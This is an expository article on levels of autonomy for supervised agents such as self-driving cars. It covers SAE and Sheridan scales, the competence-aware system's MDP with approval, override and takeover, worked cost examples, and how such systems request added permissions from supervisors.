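# Levels of autonomy for reinforcement learning agents under human control

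## Levels of autonomy and Markov decision processes

A level of autonomy is a named mode of carrying out an action, defined by what a person must or may do while a machine acts. For example, a self-driving car on a narrow two-way street may have to cross into the oncoming lane to pass a truck parked in its own lane. The person inside could take the wheel and drive around the truck. The car could instead propose the maneuver and wait for the person to approve or reject it. It could also pull out on its own while the person watches, ready to take the wheel, or while the person reads a newspaper. The maneuver is the same in each case, but the person's work and the possible failures differ.

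The person in such an arrangement is the supervisor. The supervisor approves or disapproves an action by saying yes or no before it starts. An override interrupts or replaces an action the car has already chosen or begun, and during a takeover, the supervisor drives. Whether the car should ask, wait or go depends on how likely each of these responses is and what its drawbacks are. Researchers work this out by including the supervisor in a mathematical model of decisions.

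### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) models step-by-step choice. It consists of a set of states (the situations an agent can be in), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a cost or reward for each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

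Many supervised tasks have a natural end, such as getting past the truck or delivering a parcel. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) models these tasks as stochastic shortest path problems, a form of MDP. The agent begins in a start state and looks for the route to a goal state with the lowest total cost on average. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and C(s, a) is the expected immediate cost of that action. Once the agent reaches the goal, it stays there and incurs no further cost.

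A policy π assigns an action to every state. The value of a state under a policy is the total cost the agent should expect from there to the goal:

V(s) = C(s, π(s)) + Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. A Q-value answers a slightly different question, namely what the agent should expect to pay if it takes some particular action a now and follows the policy afterwards:

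Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

The best policy picks the action with the lowest Q-value in every state, or the highest if the task gives rewards instead of costs. If a task has no natural end, researchers usually multiply later rewards by a discount factor below one so that the total stays finite.

In a simple example with two states, the car is either blocked behind the truck or past it, and the aim is to minimize V, the expected number of minutes a blocked car takes to get past. Waiting takes 1 minute, with a 0.1 probability that the truck drives off in that minute. Pulling out takes 2 minutes and gets the car past with probability 0.8; otherwise oncoming traffic forces it back behind the truck. If the car always waits, V = 1 + 0.9V, which gives 10 minutes. If it always pulls out, V = 2 + 0.2V, which gives 2.5 minutes, so pulling out is the better policy. The Q-value of waiting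 under that policy is 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25 minutes. Waiting once before returning to the better policy therefore adds 0.75 minutes to the expected time, and always waiting adds 7.5 minutes.

Here the probabilities were given, so the best policy could be calculated, which is called planning. In reinforcement learning, the agent usually starts without these probabilities. It tries actions, observes the resulting states and rewards, and adjusts its policy or its estimates of the values.

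### Where the levels came from

Engineers who had to divide work between an operator and a computer developed the idea of discrete levels of autonomy before MDPs were used for supervised machines. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms and sensors. Their report is usually cited as the origin of a ten-level scale of automation. The scale runs from a person doing the whole job to a computer doing it and deciding whether to tell the person anything. The levels in between include a computer that acts only after approval and one that leaves the person time to stop it.

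A single scale can't show that a machine does one part of a job but not another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore applied levels separately to four kinds of function: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying out the action. A car might detect every oncoming vehicle by itself but leave the decision to cross entirely to the driver.

The best-known levels today are those for road vehicles, from the engineering association SAE International, which first issued them in 2014. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines them by the roles of the driver and the automation:

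| Level | Name in the 2021 edition | The person's part while the feature is on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Either steers or controls speed, supervises the rest, steps in when necessary |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Supervises steering and speed, steps in when necessary |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Need not supervise, but must respond to a request to intervene or an evident failure |
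| 4 | High driving automation | None, within the conditions the feature is designed for |
| 5 | Full driving automation | None, wherever a typical driver could reasonably drive |

The September 2026 revision of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* keeps the six levels but replaces their short names with descriptions that state the person's role. Level 2, for instance, is now driver support "with continual driver supervision necessary and driver intervention when needed".

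None of the six levels has a person approve each maneuver before it begins, so the car that proposes to cross and waits for an answer has no level of its own. SAE International uses the level numbers as names for categories, not as a ranking, and one car can offer features at several levels. Basich and colleagues order their levels for convenience, because they expect higher levels usually to demand less of the person. Their theory also covers levels linked in a network, where a link means that the agent can move from one level to the other.

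Similar scales now exist for machines other than cars. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) adapts the vehicle levels to artificial agents in general. Its examples range from a grammar checker whose suggestions take effect only if the user accepts them to a warehouse robot that supervisors can override. Developers of language-model agents also have their own scales.

Research on software agents and robots added the idea that a machine's level of autonomy could change while it was working. In adjustable autonomy, a system can change its own level during a task, often by tightening or relaxing limits on what it may do alone. Electric Elves, an early office assistant that Mirsky describes, could reschedule a meeting without explicit approval when its user was unavailable. If the level can change during a task, someone or something has to decide when to change it, and a list of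 levels doesn't include a method for doing so.

### What a transition model adds

At SAE Level 2 the driver "intervenes as necessary", but the definition does not specify how often the driver intervenes, how fast the driver reacts or where the car ends up afterwards. SAE International explicitly defines a role by what the design expects of a person rather than by what the person does, so a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. This is sensible for classifying products, since a car should not change level each time its driver glances at a phone. However, when an agent must decide whether to pull out, the next state depends on whether its supervisor is paying attention, which the level does not indicate.

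A transition model supplies the missing probabilities. Suppose the car behind the truck needs a supervisor's approval before each attempt to pass, and a refused attempt takes the same 2 minutes as any other. If the supervisor approves half the time, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the expected time to get past rises from 2.5 minutes to 5. If the supervisor approves one time in ten, it rises to 25 minutes, and the car does better to wait the 10 minutes until the truck leaves. The two policies take equally long when the supervisor approves one request in four. The best action therefore depends on the supervisor, even when the street and the car's driving skill stay the same.

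The calculation assumes that each of the supervisor's answers is independent of the earlier ones, which is seldom true in practice. A supervisor who has just refused because a cyclist is coming will probably refuse again five seconds later. A Markov model can account for this only if the state includes the cyclist or the earlier refusal. How well the model predicts the supervisor's answers therefore depends heavily on whether the state includes whatever the supervisor is reacting to.

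Other arrangements change other parts of the model. When the supervisor drives, the probabilities of the next state depend on the supervisor's driving, which may be better or worse than the car's. Costs also change, because the supervisor's attention has value. If the model assigns no cost to attention, the lowest-cost policy may keep a person watching all day to prevent a rare delay. Basich and colleagues combine these changes in the competence-aware system, a planning model with four levels of autonomy in which the agent chooses a level together with each action.

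Mirsky discusses a model by Milliken and Milliken that chooses the level of autonomy from an estimate of the user's expertise. The model is a partially observable MDP, meaning that the agent cannot see the full state and has to infer part of it, in this case the user's skill. Mirsky calls the model orthogonal to the scale of levels and suggests that designers could use it to implement such levels.

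### Three ways to control the level

A person can choose the agent's level of autonomy directly, set which levels are permitted, or respond to individual actions. Each form of control affects a different part of the Markov decision process (MDP).

A person can choose the level directly, as a driver does by switching cruise control on or off. The level is then part of the state for the agent, and none of the agent's own actions are meant to change it. A direct choice may not take effect at once. Under SAE International's definitions, a driving automation feature at Levels 1 to 3 disengages immediately when the user asks, but at Levels 4 and 5 it may delay, for example in the middle of a tight curve or in a convoy with small gaps between vehicles.

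Basich and colleagues express permission as limits in an autonomy profile, κ, which lists the levels that the agent may use for every state and action. A developer might permit unsupervised driving only on highways, by day and in clear weather. The agent chooses only among policies that stay within κ in every state. If κ ruled out pulling around trucks at every level, the car in the example could only wait, and the restriction would add 7.5 minutes per truck. The restriction can still be worthwhile, because the person who sets the limits may know things the agent cannot detect. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Systems*, give the example of black ice that a robot's sensors miss, where the robot can obey a limit without having any representation of the danger that prompted it.

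When the supervisor responds to single actions, the agent first picks an action and a level of autonomy, and the supervisor then approves, disapproves or overrides the action. In an MDP, these responses are chance events whose probabilities the agent can estimate and plan around. This treats the supervisor as part of the environment, which simplifies the mathematics but leaves out the supervisor's own reasons and plans.

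One drive can involve all of these. For example, a manufacturer restricts a feature to freeways, the driver switches it on, and ten minutes later the driver brakes because a van has cut in.

### Who chooses, when the answer comes and what the agent learns

Systems that share control with a person differ most in who chooses the level of autonomy, when the person's response arrives, and what the agent learns from it.

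In studies of automation, invocation authority is the power to change what the machine does. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* describes arrangements in which the operator holds this authority, the computer holds it, or the two divide it by approving each other's suggestions. In mixed-initiative control, either side can take over on its own initiative. Basich and colleagues cite a switching system by Chiou and colleagues that changes the level of autonomy after comparing the robot's observed performance with the performance expected of a task expert. In Basich and colleagues' own model, a planner picks the level for person and machine together. The choice matters for safety because an agent that selects its own level can also select less supervision, unless a person has set a limit that prevents it.

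How much a supervisor can prevent by disapproving depends on when they do it. If they disapprove before the car moves, it stays behind the truck. By two seconds into the maneuver, the car is already partly in the oncoming lane, and a supervisor who overrides it then has to deal with that position, whatever the right decision was at the start. A handover, the passing of control between agent and supervisor, also takes time and can fail. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that a real transfer may be long and complicated, but they leave it out of their model to focus on choosing the level of autonomy.

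An agent can learn different things from the same override. It might treat the override as a penalty and become less likely to repeat the action. It might copy what the supervisor did next. Or it might keep driving the same way and only revise its estimate of how often the supervisor steps in at that kind of spot. Basich and colleagues use the last approach. Their agent begins with a complete model of its task, including costs, and learns only to predict the supervisor. Such an agent gets better at recognizing when it needs help, but repeated overrides behind parked trucks would not make it better at passing them.

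## The competence-aware system: four levels and their transition function

A competence-aware system is a Markov decision process in which the agent chooses a level of autonomy with each action, and the transition probabilities and costs account for the supervisor's likely responses. Basich and colleagues built it in 2020 from three smaller models. The domain model describes the task as the agent would face it alone. The autonomy model lists the levels, the situations in which the agent may use each one, and the cost of using it. The feedback model contains the agent's predictions about its supervisor. Solving the combined problem produces a policy that gives an action and a level, such as "pull out, under supervision", for every situation.

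In this system, the agent's competence for an action in a given state is the level of autonomy, such as supervised autonomy, that would have the lowest expected total cost if the agent knew the supervisor's true response probabilities. Competence therefore depends on the supervisor as well as on driving skill, and two identical cars can differ in competence because one has a more nervous supervisor.

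### The three component models

The domain model is a stochastic shortest path problem with states, actions, a transition function T and a cost function C. In the 2022 version of their model, Basich and colleagues give the car behind the parked truck three actions: stop, edge out and go. When stopped, the car can't see whether anything is coming in the other lane. Edging out lets it see without risking a crash, and going takes it into the oncoming lane. The domain model doesn't include the supervisor, so T gives the probabilities of what happens when the car takes these actions by itself.

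The autonomy model consists of the set of levels, the autonomy profile κ and a cost of autonomy μ. The main example has four levels, shown here with the responses that the 2020 version allows at each:

| Level | Name | The supervisor's part | Possible responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Carries out the action | None |
| 1 | Verified autonomy | Answers before the action starts | Approval or disapproval |
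| 2 | Supervised autonomy | Watches, ready to take control | Override or no signal |
| 3 | Unsupervised autonomy | None | No signal |

A designer can use a different set of levels. For a car that decides second by second how to pass an obstacle, Basich and colleagues leave out verified autonomy, because asking before every small movement could be impractical or even dangerous.

The limits in κ can exist for different reasons. The law might forbid autonomous driving in a school zone, or a developer might rule it out in snow because snow interferes with the car's sensors. Limits like these can stay fixed for as long as the car is in service. Other limits are tentative, so a car might at first need approval for everything it does when its view is blocked, and later be allowed to edge out unsupervised because edging adds little risk. κ depends on the action as well as the state, so the car would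 still need approval to go.

The cost of autonomy, μ, is the cost of operating at a given level, separate from the cost of the action itself. It can include the time a car waits for a remote operator to be free to approve an action, or the extra energy a robot with a limited battery uses at levels that need more detailed sensing.

The feedback model has four parts: the set of signals the agent can receive, the feedback profile λ, a human cost ρ and the human transition function τ. The signals are approval, disapproval, override and no signal. A supervisor can approve by saying yes or pressing a button, and can override by braking, accelerating or steering. The model records only which signal arrived, so an override to avoid a cyclist counts the same as one made out of impatience. λ gives the probability of each signal for a given state, action and level.

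The human cost ρ covers the supervisor's time and effort. Watching a car make a left turn takes as long as making the turn by hand but is less work, and ρ can assign the two different costs. τ gives the probabilities of the next state when the supervisor is in control. In the 2020 version, τ depends only on the state and the action the agent attempted. The model therefore predicts the same driving from a supervisor who was already watching the road and one who has just looked up from a newspaper. *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*, by Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, allows for that difference by making τ also depend on the current and previous levels.

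A real agent usually has to estimate λ and τ from the responses it receives. The calculations below treat both as known, so the agent only has to solve a planning problem.

### Why states and actions include a level

A state of the combined model is a pair (s, l), where s is the domain state and l is the level the agent used for its last action. An action is a pair (a, l′), where a is the domain action and l′ is the level at which the agent performs it. Suppose the car has been driving unsupervised, gets stuck behind the truck, and then pulls out under supervision. Its state is (blocked, unsupervised) and its action is (pull out, supervised). The level in the next state will be "supervised" whether or not the car gets past. With four levels, the two domain states "blocked" and "past" become eight states, and each domain action becomes four actions.

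The new level is part of the action so that the planner can compare levels. Pulling out with approval and pulling out unsupervised involve the same steering, but they have different costs and chances of success. Each combination of maneuver and level therefore has its own Q-value, and the planner can choose between levels the same way it chooses between stopping and going.

The state includes the previous level because the supervisor's response can depend on it. Someone who has been watching for the last minute has a better idea of what the car is doing, and may be less likely to override it, than someone who has just started watching. If the state were only "blocked", the model would have to give both supervisors the same probabilities. Including the previous level also lets a designer add a small penalty for each change of level to reduce switching back and forth.

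The only history in the state is the previous level, so the model can miss a supervisor's fatigue after an hour of manual driving or frustration with repeated switching. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that the human cost may depend on more history than this, and suggest adding a separate model of the supervisor's condition. *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models* (Costen, Rigter and colleagues, 2022) presents a framework of this kind. The system can fully observe the environment but has to infer the operator's internal state, such as fatigue or skill. In a simulated task and a computer game, this worked better than traditional formulations of shared autonomy.

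*A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) drops the list of levels. Its state includes an "interaction context", which covers who has the initiative, how the other side may respond, and whether execution is normal or in recovery. If a person's engagement is declining, the planner can weigh asking for confirmation now against the effect on their attention later. The result is still an ordinary MDP that standard methods can solve. The competence-aware system is cruder, but its named levels let a developer set explicit limits, such as banning "unsupervised" in a school zone.

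### What the planner decides and what the supervisor decides

The planner picks the level at every step. The supervisor can limit that choice in advance through κ and can respond after the planner has chosen. For example, if κ rules out unsupervised autonomy for passing a truck, the planner compares the remaining three levels and might pick supervised autonomy. At the next step, it can pick a different level.

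The planner can also assign work to the supervisor by picking "no autonomy". The transition function then assumes that the supervisor takes control and carries out the action. The equations have no term for a supervisor who is slow to take control or declines to do so.

κ and the supervisor's responses restrict the agent in different ways. The planner treats an override as an event with a probability and a cost, so it will accept frequent overrides on a route that is short enough to make up for them. A limit in κ has no price, and the planner excludes every policy that breaks it. Basich and colleagues point out that a system might not need κ at all if its supervisor always overrode any action that broke a fixed limit. Leaving out κ would move the burden of safety from the designers to the operator, and it only works if the operator never misses. If a supervisor catches 99 of 100 forbidden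 maneuvers, a limit in κ still prevents the other one.

### The transition function

The combined transition function, T̄, gives the probability that the agent moves from one domain state s to another, s′, when it attempts action a at a particular level. The 2020 version has four cases:

- No autonomy: T̄ = τ(s, a, s′)
- Verified autonomy: T̄ = λ(approval) × T(s, a, s′) + λ(disapproval) × [s = s′]
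- Supervised autonomy: T̄ = λ(no signal) × T(s, a, s′) + λ(override) × τ(s, a, s′)
- Unsupervised autonomy: T̄ = T(s, a, s′)

The bracket [s = s′] equals 1 if the next domain state is the same as the current one and 0 otherwise. Each λ depends on the state, the action, the level and the previous level, but the formulas omit these arguments to save space.

With no autonomy, the supervisor carries out the action, so the outcome depends only on the supervisor's driving. If the supervisor always gets past the truck, τ gives "past" a probability of 1.

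With verified autonomy, the car needs approval before it acts. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) specifies that the agent always gets an answer at this level, so the probabilities of approval and disapproval add up to 1. If the supervisor approves 90% of requests and 80% of the car's attempts succeed, the car gets past with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. It stays blocked with probability 0.28, of which 0.18 comes from approved attempts that fail and 0.10 from refusals.

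The refusal term assumes that the domain situation stays the same while the supervisor answers. On a real street, the truck might drive off in the meantime, or a van might come around the corner. The designer can use μ to penalize the waiting time, but a refusal changes the state only by setting the previous level to "verified". If the previous level was already "verified" when the car asked, the state is unchanged, so the car's policy gives the same action and it repeats the request.

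With supervised autonomy, the car acts at once and the supervisor may step in. If the supervisor overrides 10% of attempts and always completes the maneuver after doing so, the car gets past with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82, slightly better than the 0.80 it would manage alone.

The override term treats the attempt and the interruption as one step. Because τ depends on the state in which the attempt began, it averages over early and late overrides, even though a late override leaves the supervisor in a worse position. To distinguish them, a designer would have to divide the maneuver into shorter actions, each with its own state.

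Under unsupervised autonomy, the 2020 version includes no response from the supervisor, so the accuracy of its predictions depends entirely on the domain model, T. If T gives the car a 0.8 chance of passing a truck successfully and the true chance is 0.5, the planner will underestimate the cost of passing. The feedback profile can't correct this mistake because it predicts only the supervisor's responses.

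### The cost function

The cost of a step combines three quantities: the cost of the action C, the cost of autonomy μ and the human cost ρ. The 2020 version allows any function that turns them into a single number, and the simplest is a weighted sum:

C̄ = w₁C + w₂μ + w₃ρ

The 2022 version keeps the three costs as a list and then combines them, again usually with weights. As alternatives, Basich and colleagues mention ranking the objectives in strict order of priority or minimizing one cost while keeping another under a limit. They warn that the properties they prove for a single combined cost may not hold for these methods.

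The weights strongly affect the plan. For example, if the supervisor's time and effort have a very large weight, the planner will involve a person only when κ requires it or the agent can't finish the task alone.

### A worked example

The costs in this example come from the 2022 simulations of a car navigating a town. An obstruction blocks the car. Each attempt to pass has a base cost of 1, and the car succeeds with probability 0.8 when it drives. After a failure or a refusal, it tries again. The human cost of each attempt is 10 with no autonomy, 2 with verified autonomy, 1 with supervised autonomy and 0 with unsupervised autonomy. A disapproval adds 3, and an override adds 10 because the supervisor completes the maneuver. All weights are 1, and μ is zero.

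In each case, V is the expected total cost for a blocked car that always uses the same level.

With no autonomy, the supervisor passes the truck at the first attempt, so V = 1 + 10 = 11.

With verified autonomy and a 0.9 chance of approval, each attempt costs 1 + 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.3 on average, and the car stays blocked with probability 0.28:

V = 3.3 + 0.28V, so V = 3.3 / 0.72 = 4.58

With supervised autonomy and a 0.1 chance of an override, each attempt costs 1 + 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 3. The car stays blocked only if the supervisor doesn't step in and the car fails, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18:

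V = 3 + 0.18V, so V = 3 / 0.82 = 3.66

With unsupervised autonomy, V = 1 + 0.2V, which gives 1.25.

Unsupervised autonomy has the lowest cost, so it is the car's competence for this maneuver under the 2020 equation. But in the simulations, κ initially excludes it on blocked roads, so the planner picks supervised autonomy. This restriction adds 2.41 to the cost per obstruction.

The restriction looks wasteful only because this example has no crashes, and a failed attempt just means another try. Suppose one unsupervised attempt in a thousand ended in a collision with a cost of 2,000, and supervision prevented all such collisions. Each unsupervised attempt would then cost 1 + 2 = 3 on average. If the car otherwise carried on as before, V would rise to 3 / 0.8 = 3.75, slightly more than with supervision. The ranking of the levels can therefore depend on an event too rare for the agent to have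 experienced, which is a good reason to set some limits in advance.

The supervisor's behavior can also change the ranking. If the chance of approval falls from 0.9 to 0.5, a request has an average cost of 1 + 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 and gets the car past only 40% of the time. V is then 4.5 / 0.4 = 11.25, so handing over the maneuver immediately is better, at a cost of 11. The two options have the same expected cost when the supervisor approves about 51% of requests.

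Supervised autonomy tolerates much more intervention. If q is the chance of an override, its expected cost is:

V = (2 + 10q) / (0.8 + 0.2q)

This cost reaches 11, the cost of a takeover, when q is about 0.87. Below that, letting the car try under supervision has a lower cost than having the supervisor drive from the start. If the supervisor overrides every attempt, the cost rises only to 12, which is the cost of a takeover plus 1 for watching first. Refusals are worse than overrides in this example because an override completes the maneuver, while a refusal leaves the car behind the truck. If half of the overrides ended with the car back behind the truck, the cost at q = 0.1 would be 3.90 instead of 3.66.

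The car's skill matters as well. The simulations use success rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for roads with different numbers of lanes. With the supervisor's response rates unchanged, the expected costs are:

| Level | Success rate 0.8 | Success rate 0.5 | Success rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Verified (approval 0.9) | 4.58 | 7.33 | 18.33 |
| Supervised (override 0.1) | 3.66 | 5.45 | 10.71 |
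| Unsupervised | 1.25 | 2 | 5 |

On the hardest road, asking for approval has a much higher cost than handing over control, because every failed attempt requires a new request. Supervision is barely worthwhile there. A real supervisor would probably override the car more often on that road, and handing over control has a lower cost than supervision once the override rate exceeds about 0.17.

The results also depend on the weights. If the supervisor's costs had no weight, a takeover would cost 1 and an unsupervised pass 1.25, so the planner would choose a takeover for every truck. Unsupervised autonomy has a lower cost than a takeover once that weight exceeds 0.025.

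The example so far has ignored the previous level. Suppose that a supervisor who was already watching overrides 10% of attempts, but one who has just started watching overrides 30%. If the car arrives at the truck unsupervised and then tries to pass under supervision, its first attempt has an expected cost of 1 + 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 5. The probability that it is still blocked afterwards is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the 10% override rate applies from then on. The expected total is therefore 5 + 0.14 × 3.66 = 5.51, compared with 3.66 for a car that arrives already under supervision. With advance information about the truck, the car should switch to supervised autonomy one street early as long as this costs less than 1.85. A planner couldn't find this plan if the model's state left out the previous level.

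### What the 2022 version changes

In the 2020 equation, a supervisor who approves an action has no further influence until the action ends. If a cyclist appears two seconds after approval, the model cannot represent the supervisor grabbing the wheel. The 2022 version by Basich and colleagues corrects this by running an approved action under supervised autonomy. The first term for verified autonomy becomes the probability of approval multiplied by the transition under supervised autonomy, which includes possible overrides.

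This raises the expected cost of verified autonomy in the example. If the supervisor also overrides 10% of the attempts they have approved, the average cost of an attempt rises from 3.3 to 4.2. The chance of getting past rises slightly, from 0.72 to 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.738, and the expected total rises from 4.58 to 5.69. This excludes any extra cost for watching after the approval. Someone who has just approved a maneuver will probably override it less often, and with a 2% override rate the total is 4.81.

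The 2022 version also allows overrides at the top level. Unsupervised autonomy doesn't require anyone to watch, but a person in the car may still look up and brake, so its equation has the same form as the one for supervised autonomy. Basich and colleagues expect overrides to be rarer there, and they set their probability to zero in the simulations that the example is based on.

With an override chance of 2%, the cost of an unsupervised pass in the example rises from 1.25 to 1.49. Unsupervised autonomy has a lower cost than supervised autonomy until about 21% of attempts end in an override. A passenger who grabbed the wheel in 30% of attempts would raise the cost to 4.65, and the car's competence for the maneuver would drop from unsupervised to supervised, even though it drove no differently. Basich and colleagues accept this consequence of their definition, under which a system is only as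 competent as its supervisor believes it to be. The definition avoids an arbitrary threshold of technical performance, but a low level of competence can reflect either poor driving or a supervisor who trusts the car too little, and the level doesn't indicate which.

Both versions have one supervisor. Basich's dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* (2023), extends the model to several supervisors who differ and whose condition can change. It also shows how to extend the model to agents that can't observe the full state.

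### A supervisor who always refuses

Planning for a stochastic shortest path problem normally requires a proper policy, which reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. In *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis proved that an optimal policy exists if at least one policy is proper and every improper policy has an infinite cost from at least one state. For a finite problem, these conditions also guarantee that the optimal values are the only solution to the equations a planner solves.

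A competence-aware system can fail the first condition even if the underlying task meets it. Basich and colleagues prove this with a system that has only one level, at which the agent must ask before every action. Suppose that the start state s₀ is not a goal and that the supervisor refuses every action there. The probability of approval is 0 and the probability of disapproval is 1, so for every action a:

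T̄(s₀, a, s₀) = 0 × T(s₀, a, s₀) + 1 × 1 = 1

The agent is still in s₀ after one step, and by the same calculation after any number of steps. The choice of action makes no difference, so every policy reaches the goal with probability 0 and no proper policy exists. ∎

With the example's costs, each refused request adds 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, so the total grows without limit if refusals continue. If the supervisor approves one request in a hundred, the car's expected cost is about 746, which is high but finite. If the supervisor approves none, every policy has infinite expected cost, so a planner that minimizes expected cost cannot choose between them.

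One way to repair the model is to add the no-autonomy level, at which the supervisor takes over and is certain to complete the action. A car that may use this level can stop asking and hand over the wheel, which lowers the expected cost from infinity to 11. The planner chooses to hand over without asking first, because a request that is sure to be refused would raise the expected cost to 17. More generally, a proper policy exists if the supervisor can complete any action or task from any state and κ always permits the handover.

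Both conditions can fail. Basich and colleagues suggest, as one ethical limit on κ, that a car may not hand control to a driver who is drowsy or otherwise unfit to drive. The rule is sensible, but it removes the takeover level in those states. If the drowsy driver also refuses every request, the car is stuck again. A designer who wants both the rule and the guarantee has to provide another option, such as a remote operator or permission to pull over, and has to count being safely parked as a goal.

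*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) offers other repairs for tasks in which an agent can become permanently stuck. In the easiest case, the agent can avoid getting stuck if it plans well from the start. For example, a delivery robot might have a supervisor who never lets it leave one room. A planner that searches forward from the start state can find a route around that room, but a method that computes a value for every state won't converge, because the value of being in the room is infinite.

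If the agent can't avoid the risk, the designer can assign a finite penalty D to failure. But if the penalty applies only in states from which the goal is unreachable, a state with a small chance of success can have a higher expected cost than one with none. Kolobov and colleagues describe a state whose only action costs ε(D + 1), reaches the goal with a small probability ε, and otherwise leaves the agent stuck. Its expected cost is ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε. They therefore let the agent give up and incur D whenever the expected cost of continuing is at least D. With D = 20, a car that could only ask for approval would keep asking if its supervisor approved more than about 32% of requests, and would otherwise give up immediately.

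Their last fix is for failures that no reduction in cost could justify, such as a death on Mount Everest. The agent first maximizes its probability of reaching the goal, and considers cost only among the policies that achieve that maximum. This doesn't help with a supervisor who refuses everything, because every policy then has zero probability of success.

A takeover level and a penalty for failure also correspond to different reasons for the refusals. If the supervisor wants the car to pass the truck but doesn't trust it to do so, handing over the wheel solves the problem. If the supervisor doesn't want to pass at all, perhaps because they can see that the truck is about to leave, they won't pass after taking the wheel either, so τ should give "blocked" a high probability. If τ is set as though every takeover completes the maneuver, the car will hand over control to reach a goal that its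 supervisor has just rejected.

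## How a competence-aware system is given more autonomy

A competence-aware system gains autonomy by asking its supervisor for permission to use a new level. It has to ask because it can't learn everything from the levels it already has. For example, a car that may pull out only under supervision has no record of how its passenger reacts when it pulls out unsupervised, so it can't tell whether doing so would lower the total cost. Under what Basich and colleagues call gated exploration, the system may try a new level only after the supervisor agrees.

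### From responses to a request

A newly deployed car starts without the feedback profile λ or the human transition function τ. It estimates λ by treating each response as a labeled example, with the state, action and level as inputs and the supervisor's signal as the label. In their 2022 simulations, Basich and colleagues predicted the signals with random forests, which combine many decision trees. *Introspective Competence Modeling for AV Decision Making* (Basich, Wray and colleagues, 2021), a patent application from Nissan, Renault and the University of Massachusetts, suggests estimating τ by counting where the car ends up after each takeover. If the supervisor has taken over behind a truck 20 times and driven past it 19 times, the estimated probability that the car ends up past the truck is 0.95.

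Suppose that the car may use every level except unsupervised autonomy to pass a truck. After many supervised passes, it finds that overrides are rare by day, with a clear view and little traffic. It now expects unsupervised autonomy to have the lowest cost in those conditions, so it asks to add that level to κ. The general procedure, for a given state and action, has five steps:

1. The car acts at the permitted levels and updates its estimates of λ and τ.
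2. It recalculates the expected cost of each level.
3. It draws one level at random from the permitted levels and those adjacent to them, with cheaper levels more likely.
4. If it already has permission for that level, nothing changes. Otherwise, it asks the supervisor to add the level to κ.
5. If the supervisor says yes, the car adds the level. If the supervisor says no, κ stays the same, and a later draw can lead to the same request.

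Two levels are adjacent if no other level lies between them. A car that may use supervised autonomy can therefore request unsupervised autonomy, but a car that may only hand control to a human has to request verified autonomy first.

The simulations start from a formula in which the probability of drawing level l falls exponentially with its estimated cost q(l):

P(l) = exp(−q(l)) / Σ exp(−q(k))

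The sum runs over the permitted and adjacent levels. The randomness matters because the car's first estimate for an untried level may be far too pessimistic. With the costs of the truck example, supervised autonomy has an expected cost of 3.66. If the car assumes that half of its unsupervised attempts would end in an override, one such attempt followed by supervised ones has an expected cost of 6.37. A car that requested only levels with a lower expected cost would never request unsupervised autonomy, but the formula still draws it about 4% of the time. If the car predicts no overrides, the expected cost falls to 1.73 and the probability of drawing that level rises to about 82%.

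Basich and colleagues also adjusted the draw so that the car wouldn't neglect a level for long. Each level has a score between 0 and 1 that rises each time the level isn't drawn and returns to 0 when it is. The scores replace the costs in the final draw, so no candidate is more than about 2.7 times as likely as another.

Permission to use a level covers every later attempt at the same action in the same state, whereas approval of an action covers only one attempt. A supervisor could still receive many requests for permission. The simulated obstacle-passing task has 150 separate entries in κ, because there are three actions for each of the 50 combinations of the car's position, the oncoming car's position and who has priority. A designer could group these entries into broader requests, such as "pass trucks unsupervised by day", but the supervisor might then permit situations they hadn't thought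 about.

### Setting the first permissions

The strictest κ permits only one level for each action in each state. The planner then has no levels to compare, so the problem is only as hard as the driving task. However, the best plan may use a level that κ doesn't permit and that, depending on the starting point, the car can never reach.

The loosest κ permits every level of autonomy from the start. This makes the best plan available immediately, but planning is slower. The car may also act at levels its supervisor wouldn't want, and Basich and colleagues acknowledge in the patent application that this partly defeats the purpose of the model.

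Basich and colleagues recommend something in between, with strict limits where failure would have serious consequences and looser ones where the consequences would be minor. A car might start with few permissions around pedestrians, in poor visibility or at large, busy intersections, and with more permissions on a highway that early tests suggest is low-risk. In the navigation simulation, the car could use all four levels on unobstructed roads but was not permitted to act unsupervised at intersections or around obstructions. They also warn that early tests can make a system look more competent than it is. This is a particular problem for the initial κ, because the car never has to ask for the permissions it starts with.

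### Competence, level-safety and level-optimality

If λ_H stands for the supervisor's true response probabilities, the system's competence χ is:

χ(s, a) = argmin over l of q*(s, (a, l); λ_H)

Here q* is the Q-value under the best policy.

A system is level-safe if it may use only levels that its supervisor might allow. Basich and colleagues write κ_H(s, a) for the set of levels that the supervisor will allow with a probability above zero. The set of levels the system may use, κ(s, a), must be a subset of κ_H(s, a) for every state and action. The car can therefore be level-safe without having every level the supervisor would accept.

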